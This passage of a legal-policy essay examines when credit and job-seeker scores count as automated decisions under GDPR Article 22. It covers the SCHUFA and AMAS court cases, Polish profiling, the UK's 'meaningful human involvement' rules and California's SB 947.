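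German courts soon disagreed about both points. PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes several regional courts that took the applicants' side. Leipzig's regional court held in 2024 that an abstract risk of the score decisively influencing the decision was enough. The regional court in Bayreuth (LG Bayreuth, 2025) reasoned that companies were unlikely to pay for scores they did not rely on, and presumed a decisive influence unless SCHUFA could disprove it. The applicant also had evidence of specific refusals, and the court awarded her €3,000. The court conceded that other factors may count for more when a loan is large.

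Higher regional courts in Munich and Nuremberg required proof of the score's role in the individual refusal. A mere possibility or abstract risk of influence is not enough, according to OLG Nürnberg's *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025). The courts noted that lending law requires banks to consider factors such as income and assets, so nobody should presume that the score decides. That is a fair objection to a general presumption, but a legal duty to consider income does not show that a bank gave it any weight.

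The original case returned to Wiesbaden, where the court ruled on 19 November 2025. TeamBank had told the regulator that it requested a SCHUFA score for every application, but that the score was only one of many factors, including income and existing debts. The judges still found TeamBank's reliance on the score strong enough, whether or not other factors had also affected the result. They gave weight to the fact that SCHUFA had built a scoring model specifically for EasyCredit, using TeamBank's own experience of defaults.

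The bank's use of a made-to-measure model shows that it cared about the prediction, but it could still have overruled the model regularly. The same court made a more telling observation when it first referred the case. According to PayTechLaw, the judges noted that a poor score almost always led to refusal of a consumer loan, even where the loan otherwise looked worthwhile. If that is right, other factors rarely changed the outcome for an applicant with a poor score.

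### Can the bank's reviewer undo it?

In principle she can. If officers regularly lend to people with low scores because of what they find in the file, the score no longer settles the outcome, and calculating it is not an automated decision for that bank's applicants. PayTechLaw advises lenders who want to avoid meeting the test to show that they assess the whole case and that the score plays only a supporting role, which may include documenting human involvement.

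Like the share of drivers that Uber's reviewers cleared, regular lending to people with low scores is hard to fake, because the bank has to risk its own money. But a credit agency cannot make banks lend this way. SCHUFA's legal position depends on how its customers behave, and the records of that behavior belong to them.

The test may also cover useful decision support. A loan officer who reads every payslip and bank statement may still refuse 97 of 100 applicants with low scores, because the debts that lowered their scores would have led her to refuse them anyway. Her refusal rate, like any reviewer's rate of agreement, does not show whether she would have decided differently without the score.

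A bank could test whether the score replaces its officers' judgment by hiding the scores in a sample of files and comparing the officers' decisions with those made when the scores are shown. If they refused nearly the same people, the score would be confirming their judgment. No court in these cases appears to have had such evidence, and the Court of Justice did not ask for it.

Mike (2026) argues in *Another View on Article 22 GDPR* that intermediate outputs can be automated decisions where they "materially shape" what follows, which goes further than the Court of Justice. But most good decision support does this. If a score prompts an officer to ask one more question, and the answer gives her a reason to refuse, the score has shaped the outcome, but it would be odd to call it the decision. The Court's "determining role" is a better test, even if it is hard to tell when an output meets it.

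One reply to this worry is that Article 22 does not ban every score it covers. Someone refused a loan partly because of a score would benefit from an explanation of it, however careful the officer was. This is a good defence of the duty to explain, but a weaker one of the prohibition, under which an agency needs a statute or consent even for a score that careful officers use well.

### What an explanation has to contain

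In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union set out what people can demand. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. The information the agency then gave her suggested that her credit was very good.

An Austrian court found in 2019 that the agency had not explained itself properly, but Vienna's city authorities, who had to enforce the ruling, thought the agency had said enough. A second court appointed an expert, who concluded that the woman needed the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the agency's answer.

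The Court of Justice held that she had a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, in a form she could understand. Neither a formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that standard. The judges suggested telling her how far different data would have changed the result. The agency might say, for example, that she would have got the contract if she had lived at her address for two more years. If the rating behind the refusal differed from the one she had received, the agency also had to explain the difference.

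Agencies can no longer withhold information simply by invoking trade secrets. They have to show the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which weighs the competing interests and decides how much the applicant may see. An Austrian law that, as a rule, denied access whenever it would reveal a trade secret was therefore incompatible with the GDPR. In *CJEU Issues Judgment On Balancing The Right Of Access* (2025), A&O Shearman expects the procedure to raise questions about when and how companies should consult regulators, and to add to the regulators' workload.

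The Wiesbaden court applied these principles to SCHUFA in November 2025, more than seven years after TeamBank had refused the loan. According to PPC Land, SCHUFA must identify the data it actually used, rank them by their influence on the score, and describe how changes in the data would alter the score. It must also explain why 85.96 per cent counted as a high risk, but it may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court ordered the regulator to act but let it choose how.

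Even with a full explanation of this kind, the woman can learn only why the agency gave her a score of 85.96 per cent, not whether anyone at TeamBank considered lending to her despite it.

### Refusals with no reviewer at all

Regulators applied the test in 2025 to an easier case than TeamBank's. A consumer in Austria applied online for a contract with an energy supplier, Unsere Wasserkraft. The supplier confirmed the application, then rejected it within about a minute. datenschutz-notizen, a German data protection blog, reports that the Austrian data protection authority reconstructed the process after complaints initiated by the campaign group noyb, and found no human involvement. The supplier had relied on a score from the credit agency KSV1870.

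The authority found two automated decisions, the agency's score and the supplier's rejection. It accepted that the supplier's screening was necessary for entering into a contract, but found the score unlawful because KSV1870 had no contract with the consumer, no statute to rely on and no explicit consent. In September 2025 the authority prohibited KSV1870 from using the complainant's data to calculate scores for automated decisions unless the complainant consents. Both companies had also failed to give enough information.

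So the supplier that turned the customer away had a valid exception, but the agency that provided the score did not. This follows from the judgment but is uncomfortable, because the supplier chose to reject people automatically based on the score. According to PayTechLaw, the prevailing view among German legal writers is that an unlawfully transmitted score does not automatically make the recipient's use of it unlawful. A lender or supplier may therefore have less reason to change its process than the agency has to worry about that process.

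In another case of full automation, the Hamburg data protection authority fined a financial company €492,000 on 30 September 2025. The company had rejected credit card applications without human intervention and answered customers who asked why with standard phrases. The authority fined it for those uninformative answers, not for the automation.

Neither authority had to judge a reviewer's work. A bank that gave an employee a few seconds to confirm each rejection could still argue that its own decision was not automated. Under the SCHUFA test, that argument would help the credit agency little, because such a brief check would hardly change how much the refusal depends on the score.

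### No explanation before a refusal

Nathan Genicot identified a practical problem with the test a week after the judgment, in Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023). The same score can be a decision if one bank relies on it alone, but only information if another bank weighs it with other factors. Some of the duties to inform people apply before an agency processes their data, when it cannot know who will buy the score or how they will use it. Genicot suggested treating every credit score as a decision. He pointed to the US Fair Credit Reporting Act, which lets consumers see their scores and the main factors that lowered them, regardless of how anyone uses the scores.

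The highest courts in Austria and Germany have moved in the opposite direction. Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof, had applied the test to a public employment service two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment. Between December 2025 and June 2026, it decided several cases about credit agencies. The ruling of 11 June 2026 concerned a man whose score a mail-order company had requested in 2019. The company's system could automatically refuse payment by invoice or instalments if the score was poor. A lower court considered that enough to entitle him to an explanation.

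The Supreme Administrative Court annulled that ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a concrete decision about him. The credit agency had argued that it should not have to explain a score merely because it might "somehow, somewhere, at some point" have contributed to an automated decision. The judges agreed that this possibility was not enough. They said it was settled case law that the right to an explanation requires an automated decision under Article 22. Austria's regulator had taken a broader approach in 2020, when it granted an explanation of a decision that an algorithm had only helped a person make.

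Germany's Federal Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion on 21 October 2026 but made refusals easier to prove. It set aside four rulings from Dresden that had required SCHUFA to disclose more, and the cases must be heard again there (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026). The test is whether a company's decision about the contract depended decisively on the score (Nicolas, *SCHUFA-Urteil*, 2026). For now, SCHUFA does not have to give the four claimants any further information (Hesse, *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, 2026).

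Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut* ("Transparency only once it hurts"), calls the new rule of evidence the "lightning and thunder" rule. If SCHUFA sends a score and a refusal follows promptly, courts presume that the score caused the refusal. Applicants no longer need the bank's internal records, which they could rarely get. The presumption will sometimes be wrong, since a bank may promptly refuse a person with no income regardless of their score. SCHUFA does not hold the bank's records either, but it has contracts with the banks and can request them more easily than a rejected customer can.

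The rule only partly removes the difficulty. A refusal one minute after the score arrives is strong evidence that nobody weighed anything else. The evidence is much weaker if the refusal comes two weeks later, though the application may have spent that time in a queue and then received only ten seconds of attention.

Hubrig objects that people get a detailed explanation only after they have lost a loan or a flat, and that they should be able to question the system before it excludes them. The courts can answer that the Court of Justice tied the right to scores that decide something, and that an unused score has not decided anything. That is the more natural reading of the judgment, but it does little to help someone who wants to correct a mistake before applying for a mortgage.

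### SCHUFA's new score

SCHUFA has since made its scores easier to check. On 17 March 2026 it introduced a model with 12 criteria instead of about 250, and replaced percentages with points from 0 to 999. People can see their data and score in a free account and calculate the score themselves. SCHUFA calls the changes voluntary, but Huertas reports in *The 2026 SCHUFA score reforms and implications for financial services firms* that commentators thought the Court of Justice had left it little choice.

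A person who has never defaulted gets 264 points for that criterion. Someone who settled a default a year ago gets 135 and can see that the default lowered their score by 129 points. This explanation is close to what the Court of Justice suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case, and people can get it without first being refused credit.

The reform does not reduce lenders' reliance on the score. A bank that automatically refuses everyone below 500 points relies on the new score as heavily as on the old one, and its customers cannot see this cutoff in their SCHUFA accounts. Members of the German parliament complained in a question printed by the Bundestag (2026) that the new model left the structural problems unsolved.

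SCHUFA's old industry-specific scores remain available alongside the new one until the end of 2028, and by March 2026 only about a quarter of the companies that had used them had switched. Until then, an applicant who checks the free account after a refusal may see a score that the bank never used.

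## Austria's job-seeker score: advisers with the final word

Two weeks after the SCHUFA judgment, Austria's Supreme Administrative Court applied the "draws strongly" test to the country's public employment service, the Arbeitsmarktservice (AMS). The AMS had developed a program that estimated each client's chances of getting a job. An adviser would see the estimate, talk to the client and place them in one of three groups, which affected the help they were offered.

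The program was called the Arbeitsmarktchancen-Assistenzsystem (AMAS), roughly "labour market opportunities assistance system". The AMS began designing it in 2016, tested it from late 2018 and planned to make it compulsory for advisers from 1 January 2021, but the data protection authority banned it before then. The courts then took five years to decide whether AMAS fell outside Article 22 because advisers made the final decision, and the program no longer existed when the AMS won.

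### Two probabilities and three groups

In its 2023 ruling, the Supreme Administrative Court listed ten kinds of data that went into AMAS: the client's age group, gender, citizenship group, education, health impairments, caring duties, occupation and earlier career, the state of the regional job market, and how long the AMS had been handling the case. A regression model, which estimates from past records how strongly each characteristic is associated with finding work, turned these into an "integration chance".

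Each client had a short-term chance, the probability of working for at least three months within the next seven months, and a long-term chance, the probability of working for at least six months within the next two years. *Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* (Allhutter, Cech, Fischer and colleagues, 2020) describes the thresholds and what the AMS planned for each group.

| Group | Estimated chance | Planned support |
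|---|---|---|
| High | Above 66% in the short term | Less, because the AMS expected these clients to find work without further training |
| Medium | Everyone else | The most, including the main share of spending on programmes |
| Low | Below 25% in the long term | Less, with an outside organisation looking after the client |

The AMS justified this by its experience that expensive programmes did little to improve the hiring chances of the high and low groups.

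Critics objected most to the use of gender. In a version of the model that the developers published as an illustration, being a woman lowered the score by 0.14. If the model was a logistic regression, the usual kind for a yes-or-no outcome, that deduction would lower a 68 per cent chance to about 65 per cent. This would put a woman just below the upper threshold, so she would qualify for more support than an otherwise identical man. If the same deduction applied to the long-term estimate, it would lower 27 per cent to about 24 per cent, and she would qualify for less support than he would. The model also counted caring duties only for women, because the AMS had found they barely affected men's prospects. The AMS said the system captured the "harsh reality" of the labour market.

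The low group may have lost less than these plans suggest. According to PPC Land's *Austrian court rules employment algorithm complies with GDPR Article 22*, the fullest account of the final ruling, people in the low group could still use 90 to 95 per cent of support measures and were excluded only from expensive specialised training. But that training might have been the only support that mattered to a client who needed to retrain for a new occupation.

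### What an adviser could change

The AMS's guidelines required the adviser to interview the client, discuss the calculated chance and then choose the client's group. AMAS had no data on motivation, addiction, debts or housing, and it sorted education into only three levels. Suppose it gave a 55-year-old carpenter with a back injury a 20 per cent chance, even though a former employer had promised him a job running the workshop in spring. An adviser who heard about the promise could move him to a higher group, and the program could not overwrite the correction later.

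Advisers also received a text explaining each classification. If a value looked wrong, they could ask an "AMAS representative" in their regional office to check it. According to training material summarised in NEGZ's *KI in der Verwaltung* ("AI in public administration", 2025), they were to treat the program as a second opinion.

Under the guidelines, advisers also had to note in the support agreement when a client explicitly disagreed with them about the client's prospects. Neither the 2023 ruling nor PPC Land mentions a duty to give written reasons for overruling the program. Such a duty would probably have made the system worse, because it would have given busy advisers a reason to leave the program's value unchanged. The AMS could still see how often advisers changed values, because its offices monitored the corrections.

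An adviser could change a client's group, but not necessarily the policy attached to it. She might agree that a client's chance was only 20 per cent and still think that an expensive course would help. If the policy strictly excluded the client's group from such courses, she could get the client a place only by recording better prospects than she believed the client had. She might well have been right about the course. *Algorithmic Profiling*, an evaluation from the Austrian economic research institute WIFO, found no systematic evidence that programmes were less effective for people with low predicted prospects than for those with medium ones. It concluded that moving resources from the first group to the second, as the AMS proposed, would not bring the expected efficiency gains.

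### A ban before the launch

The data protection authority issued its ban on 16 August 2020, to take effect on 1 January 2021 unless the AMS had a suitable legal basis by then. The authority mainly objected that the law set out the AMS's tasks without authorising it to profile people. In its view, profiling produced new information about a client, so the statute had to mention it expressly.

The authority also considered AMAS an automated decision under Article 22. It accepted that internal guidelines left the final decision to advisers, but argued that the guidelines did not bind the AMS and that outsiders could not check whether staff followed them. Some advisers might therefore decide on the score alone. In court it added that shorter consultations would lead advisers to adopt the score routinely.

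This worry was plausible because the AMS wanted AMAS partly to save time. *Fairness in Algorithmic Profiling*, a study of the system, describes one aim as helping caseworkers assess clients accurately in the shortest possible time, so that they could process more cases. An interview would not protect the carpenter if it ended before the workshop job came up.

The Federal Administrative Court lifted the ban on 18 December 2020. It read Article 22 as covering only decisions made without any human intervention. The judges relied on the AMS's instructions, which they regarded as binding on its staff. The instructions required an interview and gave the adviser the final decision. The AMS had also trained its advisers not to accept the result without question.

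The court declined to consider whether advisers would routinely adopt the values, although quasi-automation depends on whether they do. It held that the lawfulness of the processing was separate from the AMS's success in preventing misuse, and that it had to decide only on lawfulness. Under that approach, an organisation could stay outside Article 22 with a well-written manual, whereas the Article 29 Working Party's guidance looks at whether reviewers actually influence results.

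### Why the last word was not enough

The Supreme Administrative Court overturned this ruling on 21 December 2023. It agreed with the AMS on much of the legal basis. It held that advising jobseekers was not an exercise of sovereign power, so a stricter Austrian rule for public authorities did not apply. It also found the existing statute clear enough to permit the ordinary processing of clients' data, including health data. These findings did not settle whether AMAS complied with Article 22.

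The judges held that calculating the integration chance would itself be an automated decision if the result decisively determined a client's group. An adviser's formal right to make the final decision could not prevent this, since the bank in the SCHUFA case had also made the final decision on the loan. The instructions and training might show that advisers did not rely *solely* on AMAS, but AMAS could still have been decisive.

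To settle that, the court needed to know which other factors advisers took into account, how much those factors counted, and how the AMS intended advisers to use the score. The lower court had not established these facts, so the judges sent the case back for an oral hearing. If AMAS turned out to be an automated decision, the AMS would need a law that authorised it and protected the people affected. The judges saw no such provision in the statute governing the AMS, but they left the lower court to check for another legal basis.

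Some later accounts overstate this ruling. *Automated Decisions in Public Administration Processes* (Ferrari Zumbini and Monaco, 2025) says that the court classified AMAS as an automated decision. But the judgment is conditional, and the judges wrote that they could not yet assess conclusively whether the score was decisive.

The ruling did extend the SCHUFA test to an organisation that both calculates the score and uses it. In SCHUFA, the Court of Justice was concerned that the credit agency did not have to explain its score and the bank could not. That gap did not exist here, because the AMS ran the program, employed the advisers and held the client's file. The Austrian judges argued more generally that an organisation should not escape Article 22 through a possibly "purely formal" separation between the calculation and the decision it influences. On this reasoning, the test can apply to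 any office that scores people for its own staff.

### The advisers' role in the 2025 ruling

On 1 September 2025 the Federal Administrative Court again ruled in favour of the AMS. According to Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025), the court found that advisers retained full authority over the decision and could use additional information to override the program. The court allowed no ordinary appeal, but the data protection authority could still attempt an extraordinary one.

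Much of the evidence had already come up in 2020, including the guidelines, the training and the interview. This time the judges asked whether the advisers' role was substantive, and PPC Land reports that they found it was. An interview always came before the assessment. Advisers had learned to consider what the program left out, and were "authorized or even obliged to deviate" from its value in each individual case. The judges also pointed to the monitoring of corrections, which would let the AMS intervene if advisers routinely accepted the values, and to ombudsmen who handled clients' complaints.

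The interview is the strongest of these facts because it could bring out information the program lacked, and it took place before anyone chose a group. In the Uber case the Court of Appeal gave similar weight to a conversation with one driver, and the AMS required a conversation with every client. The rule against overwriting corrections is weaker evidence, because it shows that a correction would last but not that advisers would make any. Monitoring would help only if someone acted on the results.

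The data protection authority had cited expert reports that people tend to adopt algorithmic recommendations without using their discretion. The court answered that the AMS had taken enough precautions, and it saw "no indications" that advisers would still treat the score as decisive.

The AMS's legal victory came too late to be useful. Johannes Kopf, the head of the AMS, said that the ban had forced the agency to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020, destroying almost all of an innovation worth about €2.5 million. According to The International's *AMS Wins Legal Battle Over Scrapped Job-Matching Tool*, he ruled out reviving the program and said that one would probably use AI today instead of regression.

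### Can a court judge a practice that barely began?

AMAS never went into compulsory nationwide use, so in 2025 the judges had to predict how advisers would behave. The pilot could have provided evidence, especially a count of how often advisers changed a client's group, and for which clients, but PPC Land's account of the ruling includes no such count. Even a good count would have been limited evidence, because advisers who know they are in a contested trial may be more careful than colleagues who have used the program for three years.

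A court can still check in advance whether advisers have the power to change the result, see information that the program lacks, and would have time for a proper interview under the planned caseload. It can reject a design that fails on these points without waiting for clients to be harmed. Passing these checks is less conclusive, since advisers with every opportunity to disagree may still not do so. It would make sense to approve a design that passes for a limited period, and to require the office to report how often advisers change the result and to give the regulator a sample of interviews to examine. Eurofound describes the ruling as supporting AMAS provided that human oversight remains integral to the assessment, but someone needs to check that it does.

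The Austrian court also treated missing evidence differently from the Amsterdam Court of Appeal. Uber lost in the cases of three drivers because it could not show that its reviewers had influenced the decisions, whereas the AMS won partly because nothing indicated that its advisers would follow the score blindly. The difference is understandable because Uber had already removed the drivers and should have had records of how it did so, while the AMS had run only a pilot and had deleted its data because of the ban. By stopping AMAS before the launch, the authority protected jobseekers from a system that might have decided for their advisers, but it also ended the only trial that could have shown whether the system would do so.

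### Poland's clerks and the computer

Poland began using a comparable system routinely in 2014. *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article by Jędrzej Niklas for the Berlin internet research institute HIIG, describes it. Job centres collected 24 pieces of data about each unemployed person, partly at registration and partly in a computer-based interview, and the software gave each piece between 0 and 8 points. The total put the person in one of three profiles, which determined the kinds of help they could apply for. About 2 per cent of unemployed people were in profile I, 65 per cent in profile II and 33 per cent in profile III.

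Profile III had the most serious consequences. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that the roughly one third of unemployed people whom the system classed as lacking "employment potential" were formally excluded from most labour market programmes. Someone given the wrong profile could therefore miss out on a training place, as could have happened in Austria to someone put in the wrong group.

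The designers intended the software to advise a clerk, who would make the final decision. But many clerks treated the computer as the "definitive decision-maker", according to Niklas. Others used the profile as one part of a broader assessment, and some adjusted it to what the unemployed person wanted. The software was therefore decision support for some clerks and quasi-automation for others, although all had the same formal role.

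The system's rules discouraged disagreement by making a profile difficult to change. Niklas found that the software did not accurately reflect the legal text on this point. Mazur, who studied how programmers had turned the Polish law into software, also found discrepancies and concluded that some amounted to political decisions. A clerk may have a formal power that the software makes hard to use, and a court that reads only the statute or the guidelines would miss this.

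The interview questions sounded open, but the software accepted only fixed answers, such as one of 22 options for the main obstacle to returning to work. If the carpenter had told a clerk in a Polish job centre about his promised job, the clerk might have had no matching answer to select. Unemployed people also had little basis for disputing the result, because the authorities treated the scoring method as confidential. They published the questions only after the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, intervened, and the scoring rules only after a court judgment.

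Poland's data protection authority, Ombudsman, trade unions and civil society groups criticised the system. The Ombudsman referred it to the Constitutional Court, and by January 2018 the government had acknowledged problems and said it planned to change the mechanism.

Polish experience supports the Austrian authority's fear that advisers with the final word may not use it, but it cannot show what Austrian advisers would have done. The AMS explained its classifications to staff, told them to discuss the result with the client and planned to check for routine acceptance, and these differences from Poland could have mattered. *How context matters* (2025), a study of Polish caseworkers, found that their oversight depended on policy, organisation, professionalism and technology, so the same formal power could lead to careful review in one office and rubber-stamping in another.

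Even a record of how often clerks overruled the Polish software might not have shown who decided. The profile depended on answers that clerks entered during the interview, so a clerk could have chosen answers to get a particular result. The file would then show the clerk agreeing with the computer, although the clerk had settled the outcome.

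## British and Californian statutes that say how much a person must do

The Dutch and Austrian judges had to work out from the word "solely" and from non-binding guidance how much a reviewer must do. Legislators in the UK and California have since put more detail into the law. In Britain, a decision now counts as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement", though the act does not define "meaningful". In California, an act signed in September 2026 sets out what a person must do before an employer dismisses or disciplines someone mainly on a program's output. Most of the act's duties depend on the word "primarily", which it does not define.

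### The British definition

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, with an Article 22 that closely followed the European one. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced that article with four new ones, 22A to 22D, which came fully into force on 5 February 2026.

Under Article 22A, a decision is solely automated if no person played a meaningful part in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. As in the EU, the special rules apply only to decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

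The larger change is that the UK now allows most solely automated decisions if the organisation provides safeguards, whereas the EU prohibits them unless one of three exceptions applies. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO Consults on Draft Automated Decision-Making Guidance* (2026) quotes the British regulator describing this as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards".

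Article 22B keeps a prohibition in two situations. The first is when a decision uses sensitive data, unless the person explicitly consents or there is a substantial public interest and either contractual necessity or legal authority. The second is when the organisation relies on a "recognised legitimate interest", one of a set of pre-approved purposes that it can pursue without weighing them against people's rights.

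The safeguards in Article 22C require the organisation to give people information about the decision and enable them to make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The article does not expressly require the intervention to be meaningful. Under the act's parallel rules for law enforcement, however, the police may withhold the safeguards for reasons such as protecting an investigation, but must then promptly reconsider the decision with "meaningful human involvement". A court would probably expect more than a perfunctory second approval from an ordinary organisation too, but it would have to read that requirement into the text.

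Ministers can change much of this without a new act. Article 22D lets the Secretary of State make regulations, subject to Parliament's approval, specifying whether there is meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. Ministers could use this power to establish that confirming a list of scores never counts as meaningful involvement, or that a hurried check in an overloaded office does.

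The act also sets a much weaker test for the intelligence services. Their decisions count as entirely automated only if the process lacks "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision". The housing clerk with forty files to clear before lunch would pass that test every time, because her screen lets her depart from the score. Under Article 22A, that opportunity would not be enough by itself.

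### What the regulator expects of a reviewer

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, explained the new definition in draft guidance of 31 March 2026. According to *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), a reviewer should assess the decision while the outcome can still change, and should have the discretion and authority to alter it. The reviewer should also have enough training to understand the system's logic, limitations and risks, and consider the relevant data and factors behind the decision.

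Reviewers should meet these criteria each time they make a decision about someone. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have had no human involvement. The reviewer must act before the decision takes effect, and the organisation should keep a record of what the reviewer did. Neither designing the system nor typing in the data counts as involvement. The rule about data entry works well for a clerk who copies figures from a form, but less well for the Polish clerks who could choose interview answers to produce the profile they wanted.

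The ICO's last criterion covers the information "on which the decision was based". A reviewer could satisfy it by studying everything the program used and still miss a fact the program never had. The conversations with Austrian jobseekers and with the fourth Uber driver mattered because they could reveal such facts.

One of the ICO's examples sets a low standard. A clocking-in system flags an employee who has been late a certain number of times, and an HR manager reviews the data and issues a warning. The ICO counts this as meaningful human involvement without mentioning how long the manager spent, what training she had or whether she asked why the employee was late. Anyone applying the five criteria would want to know all of that. The example is easier to defend if the system only counts late arrivals, because the manager can understand a count at a glance, unlike a score built from dozens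 of weighted factors.

The ICO took a stricter view when it examined how employers recruit. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* reports that most of the employers it dealt with believed they were using automated tools to support decisions, because a hiring manager looked at the scores and selected the candidates. The evidence suggested that many decisions were solely automated in practice. In the ICO's case study, a tool rates candidates red, amber or green. The manager is trained to review everyone, but reads the green applications, looks at some of the amber ones and only glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concluded that the manager had rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections.

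In this example, all the candidates go through the same process with the same manager, but only the rejected ones have been subject to a solely automated decision. This is a sensible way to apply the test, because the rejected candidates are the ones who need protection. Under this approach, an employer cannot defend its process by showing how carefully it chose the people it hired. It would need evidence that managers opened the low-scoring applications and sometimes advanced one.

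None of this guidance is final. The Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to that day's announcement by the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport. In its report of 13 November, *AdTech 3.0* (2026), the regulator still described its guidance on AI and automated decisions as forthcoming. The older version remains available until the final one is published, according to the ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), and the final text will inform a statutory code of practice. Until 20 November, the regulator was also collecting evidence for that code on AI agents, including how companies log what the agents do, according to Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026).

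### Does the British rule still reward a token review?

Wagner's objection to the European rule also applies to the British one. An organisation owes the person none of the four safeguards if its reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful, so it gains by describing a quick confirmation as a review. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report on public services by the London Office of Technology and Innovation and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that human review helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and that data protection law may also require it separately. An organisation can carry out a poor review and still claim that the decision was not solely automated, and the person affected would find this hard to detect.

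However, an organisation gains less from adding a nominal reviewer in Britain than in the EU. A British lender no longer needs contractual necessity, consent or a statute to let an algorithm reject people using ordinary data. It can automate openly and provide the safeguards, which may cost less than paying staff for nominal reviews. The ICO tells employers that they can choose whether to automate. An organisation that expects few complaints therefore has little reason to add a reviewer just for show.

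The incentive remains strong for organisations that expect many complaints, and is even stronger for those that use sensitive data. If a program recommends dismissals partly on the basis of sickness records, the prohibition in Article 22B does not apply when a reviewer's involvement counts as meaningful. Organisations also mislabel decisions without trying to evade the law. The employers in the ICO's study mostly seem to have believed that their managers were deciding. However, the ICO began that study before the new definition existed, so its findings are not evidence of how employers have reacted to the change.

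Opponents of the bill worried instead that it would let a computer take significant decisions with no human involved. They accepted that a person in the loop was an imperfect protection but saw it as a safety net. Their criticism is in tension with Wagner's. Making open automation harder will give more organisations a reason to keep a nominal reviewer, while making it easier will leave more people facing a decision that nobody considered, though they will at least be entitled to challenge it.

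People can use the right to challenge only if they know they have it. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights heard evidence of AI systems flagging workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause. Its report *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) warned that people are often unaware that AI is affecting them and that gaps in regulation will leave some without redress.

### A public body's duty to inquire

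British public bodies also have a common law "duty to inquire", which does not depend on whether a decision counts as automated. Huq (2026), in *The Machine Recommends, the Official Signs*, argues that this duty should apply when an official adopts an AI system's recommendation, even if the official's involvement is meaningful and Article 22C therefore offers no protection.

The duty comes from a dispute over schools in Tameside, in the north of England, which reached the country's highest court in the 1970s. The local council had agreed to replace its selective grammar schools with comprehensives. After an election, a new council decided to keep the grammar schools, which meant choosing their pupils before term began. The teachers threatened not to help. The education secretary thought the decision unreasonable and ordered the council to carry out the original plan.

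Lord Diplock, one of the judges, considered whether the minister had asked himself the right question and had taken reasonable steps to get the information he needed to answer it. The minister knew about the teachers' threat but had not found out whether the council could run a reasonably satisfactory selection without them, so he had not properly informed himself.

Huq applies the second part of this reasoning to software. When an AI system materially influences a decision, officials should check whether the system is suitable and reliable, as well as looking into the facts of the case, and the more they rely on it, the more they should find out. The housing office would need to know how often its score was wrong and perhaps for which kinds of tenant. Lord Diplock's first question could be just as difficult for the office, because a clerk who checks only whether a score is below the cutoff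 has not asked whether the applicant qualifies for support.

The standard for finding a breach is high. In *Plantagenet Alliance* (2014), the High Court held that it is mainly for the authority to decide how much to investigate. Courts step in only if no reasonable authority could have thought it had enough information. Paul Craig, an administrative law scholar, doubts this is enough for AI and suggests that courts review decisions more closely where fundamental rights are at risk. Huq thinks the existing standard is adequate, because heavy reliance on a system makes information about its reliability central to a rational decision. In *Balajigari* (2019), the Court of Appeal held that having the relevant information matters more when an authority has wider discretion, which gives Huq's view some support.

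Huq's argument is strongest against an authority that bought a program and never tested it. It would be weaker against one that commissioned a good validation study and then let its clerks confirm every score without reading it. That authority would have made inquiries about the system, so a claimant would have to show that it knew too little about the individual case. The claimant also has to bring a judicial review, which few people refused a small benefit will do. Lord Sales (2025), a Supreme Court judge, gave a lecture on how judicial review is and is not yet suited to scrutinising AI in government. The duty binds public authorities in their public functions, so it would not help someone whom a private company has dismissed.

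### California's distinction between "solely" and "primarily"

California's SB 947, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 30 September 2026, is aimed mainly at private employers and applies from 1 July 2027. The office of Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, promoted it as the No Robo Bosses Act and the first law of its kind in the United States.

The act covers any automated decision system whose score, classification or recommendation assists or replaces human discretion and materially affects people, so a system can be covered even if a manager makes every decision. The final text, printed in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), sets duties according to how heavily the employer relies on the system when disciplining or dismissing an employee.

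An employer may not rely "solely" on the system. If it relies "primarily" on the output, it must direct a human to corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the output or other relevant information, such as managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision. An employer that relies on the system, but not primarily, has none of these duties.

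The act does not define either word. In *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace*, the law firm Fisher Phillips raised the same problem with SB 7, an earlier bill that Newsom vetoed. The firm saw no clear guidance on the threshold. An employer could say that it stopped relying solely on the program as soon as a manager looked at the file. On that reading, the ban covers only dismissals that nobody looks at, and rubber-stamped dismissals come under the duty to corroborate.

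The reviewer may use the same data as the program, which weakens that duty. If a scanner wrongly records that a warehouse worker stopped for twenty minutes, the program's score will be low and the scanner's log will match it. The reviewer has then checked the calculation but not whether the worker actually stopped. An earlier version required the reviewer to "conduct an independent investigation" and compile supporting information, according to a California Legislature committee analysis. That wording would have made it much harder to treat rereading the scanner log as corroboration.

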